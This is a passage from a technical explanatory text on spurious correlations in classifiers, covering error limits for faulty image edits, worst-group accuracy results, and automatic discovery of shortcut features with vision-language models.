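R is the total log-odds of the remaining shortcuts, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. If the developer edits every background in the bird data but leaves a watermark that matches 85% of the time, the limit is (0.90 − 0.85)/0.80, or about 6%. At that limit, the mistaken edits have reduced the shape's match rate to 85%, the same as the watermark's. With no remaining shortcut, the limit is 50%.

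In the experiment with birds and watermarks, Alavi edited the backgrounds and replaced the bird with the wrong kind in 5% of the edits. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The limits calculated in advance were too high because the formula assumed equal numbers of each kind of bird, but only 21% belonged to the smaller class. Correcting for this imbalance lowered the limit from 10% to 3% with the watermark left in place, and from 50% to 21% with both shortcuts neutralized.

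A network that fits every training example is especially vulnerable to bad edits. In a simulation where a remaining shortcut always matched the original label, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, because the shortcut was the only rule that fit all the examples. Alavi recommends regularization and a manual check of a sample of edits. In the bird experiment, such a check rejected the edits that swapped the birds. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

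### When the spurious feature carries real information

Even a correctly named spurious feature may be useful. In the two-cue bird example, following the background is more accurate than following the shape when the background matches the label in more than 90% of new images. If the classifier is used only on birds from the same stretch of coast, ignoring the background lowers its accuracy from 95% to 90%.

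The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, ERM was 99.2% accurate on data like the training set, but the animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. The shortcuts had helped the model correctly classify images in which the animal was hard to identify. Alavi also cites Khani and Liang (2021), who showed that removing a spurious feature from a regression model can lower its accuracy and affect some groups more than others.

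Whether ignoring a feature helps depends on how much of its information remains valid. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies models that choose an algorithm for a given problem, divides the squared error in deployment into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{h} - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h - \bar{h})^2\big]$$

Here h is the prediction, and h̄ is its average over the values of the spurious feature with the core features held fixed. The second part is the error caused by relying on the spurious feature. If backgrounds become random, the ERM bird classifier's predicted probabilities have a squared error of 0.262, of which 0.113 comes from relying on the background.

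The formula holds only if the spurious feature adds no information about the label in deployment once the core features are known. If the background still matched the label 75% of the time, h̄ would discard some useful evidence along with the misleading evidence. The 2026 paper makes the same point about its own features, some of which still carry valid information. A developer may then prefer a target effect, or an augmentation that keeps the useful part of the background.

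### When two features never separate

Reweighting depends on examples in which the core and spurious features disagree. Suppose the background agrees with the bird's visible shape in every image, and both match the label 90% of the time. Weights that reduce the background's match rate to 50% also reduce the shape's to 50%, so even the best predictor on the weighted data does no better than chance.

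The effective sample size shrinks as exceptions become rarer. If the background and shape both match the label in every image, two of the four groups are empty. Importance weights are then undefined, group DRO has no loss to minimize for the empty groups, and a conditional penalty has nothing to compare because each label appears with only one background.

Empty groups are more likely when there are several shortcuts. In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, each of four shortcuts matched the label 95% of the time. All four would mislead in only about one image in 160,000, so the training set of 8,000 images probably had no such image. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for Just Train Twice, 34.4% for group DRO, and 43.6% for last-layer retraining. A method that edited the shortcuts reached 71.3%, because the edits created the missing combinations.

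Edits can therefore help where weights can't, provided that someone knows how to change one feature and leave the other alone.

### Finding spurious features automatically

Vision-language models can now suggest which features might be spurious. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, have one describe every training image and collect the nouns and adjectives. They then score each word a for each class c by

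$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh\left|\,\log\frac{\text{accuracy on images of } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on images of } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

If the classifier is 99% accurate on waterbirds with "water" in the description and 60% accurate on the others, "water" scores 0.46. A core feature can also have a high score. If accuracy is 98% when the description mentions a long bill and 70% when it doesn't, "bill" scores 0.32. The score measures how strongly a word is associated with correct answers, so it can't show which features the classifier should use.

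If every image of a class has the attribute, the score is defined as zero because there are no images without it to compare against. This sensibly excludes words for the object itself, but it also excludes a background that never varies, which may be the strongest shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues likewise note that automatic detection methods assume that a few examples lack the spurious feature.

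Finding a group of failures doesn't identify their cause. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that a group may fail because of one cue, several cues or missing evidence for the correct answer. If a tool finds that a bird classifier fails on dark photographs, for example, the cause may be that the birds are hard to see.

Someone still has to decide which candidates are spurious. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, showed people 5,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and a feature inside a trained network, and they judged 630 of the pairs spurious. The same flower feature was core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", so a list of spurious features that left out the classes would have been wrong for one of them. The process also found that skin colour was correlated with the label in a standard hair colour dataset,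 where nobody had designated it as spurious.

Newer systems automate this judgment too. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image descriptions and language models to find unexpected associations in vision-language models. Alavi's system compares descriptions of images the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with descriptions of images it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses and discards any that describe the object instead of its surroundings. The system then edits the images to test the remaining hypotheses.

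The next table shows worst-group accuracy for Alavi's system. In the third row, the system found the shortcuts itself but used exact editing tools that the researcher supplied.

| Source of the correction | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Shortcuts and edits chosen by hand | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Shortcuts found automatically, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | – |
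| Shortcuts and edits both automatic | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

With exact tools, automatic discovery did as well as a list written by a person. But the supplied tools covered only the shortcuts in these benchmarks, so choosing among them was easier than an open search. With generated edits, the system did much worse, and only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. In the hair-colour task, where sex was the spurious feature, a check on the edits removed the edit that changed sex directly.

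Automatic checks can make the opposite mistake and accept harmful edits. Alavi also tried a network that learned to propose its own edits, and used CLIP to check that the object was still there. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79–92% of those edits.

For text, the patterns that *UNMASK* finds can replace human group labels. In a dataset of online comments, its ten patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups but missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with groups based on nine of the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare this with a published 70.1% for human labels.

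They also tried the ten single words most associated with a label, which were all insults. An insult is real evidence that a comment is toxic, so a system that treats every strong predictor as spurious would discard part of the core feature. These words gave 64.8% with last-layer retraining. But with a product of experts, the words did better than the *UNMASK* patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%, so the value of a discovered feature also depends on the method that uses it. *UNMASK* can't find a topic or writing style that simple code can't detect.

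Automatic discovery is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the models that suggest and judge the features use knowledge from their own training. For example, a language model has learned from text that a duck in a car park is still a duck. This knowledge is probably good for familiar objects and less reliable for a sheet-metal sensor or an unusual medical scan. The models can also share the classifier's weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a benchmark for spurious correlations in vision-language models. In tests by Mohammad and Younis, some of these models reported objects merely because they fit the scene.

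The language model also needs information about the classifier's task. Alavi's rule of discarding hypotheses about the object suits a classifier that identifies birds, but it would protect the wrong feature, the bird, in one that sorts the same photographs by habitat.
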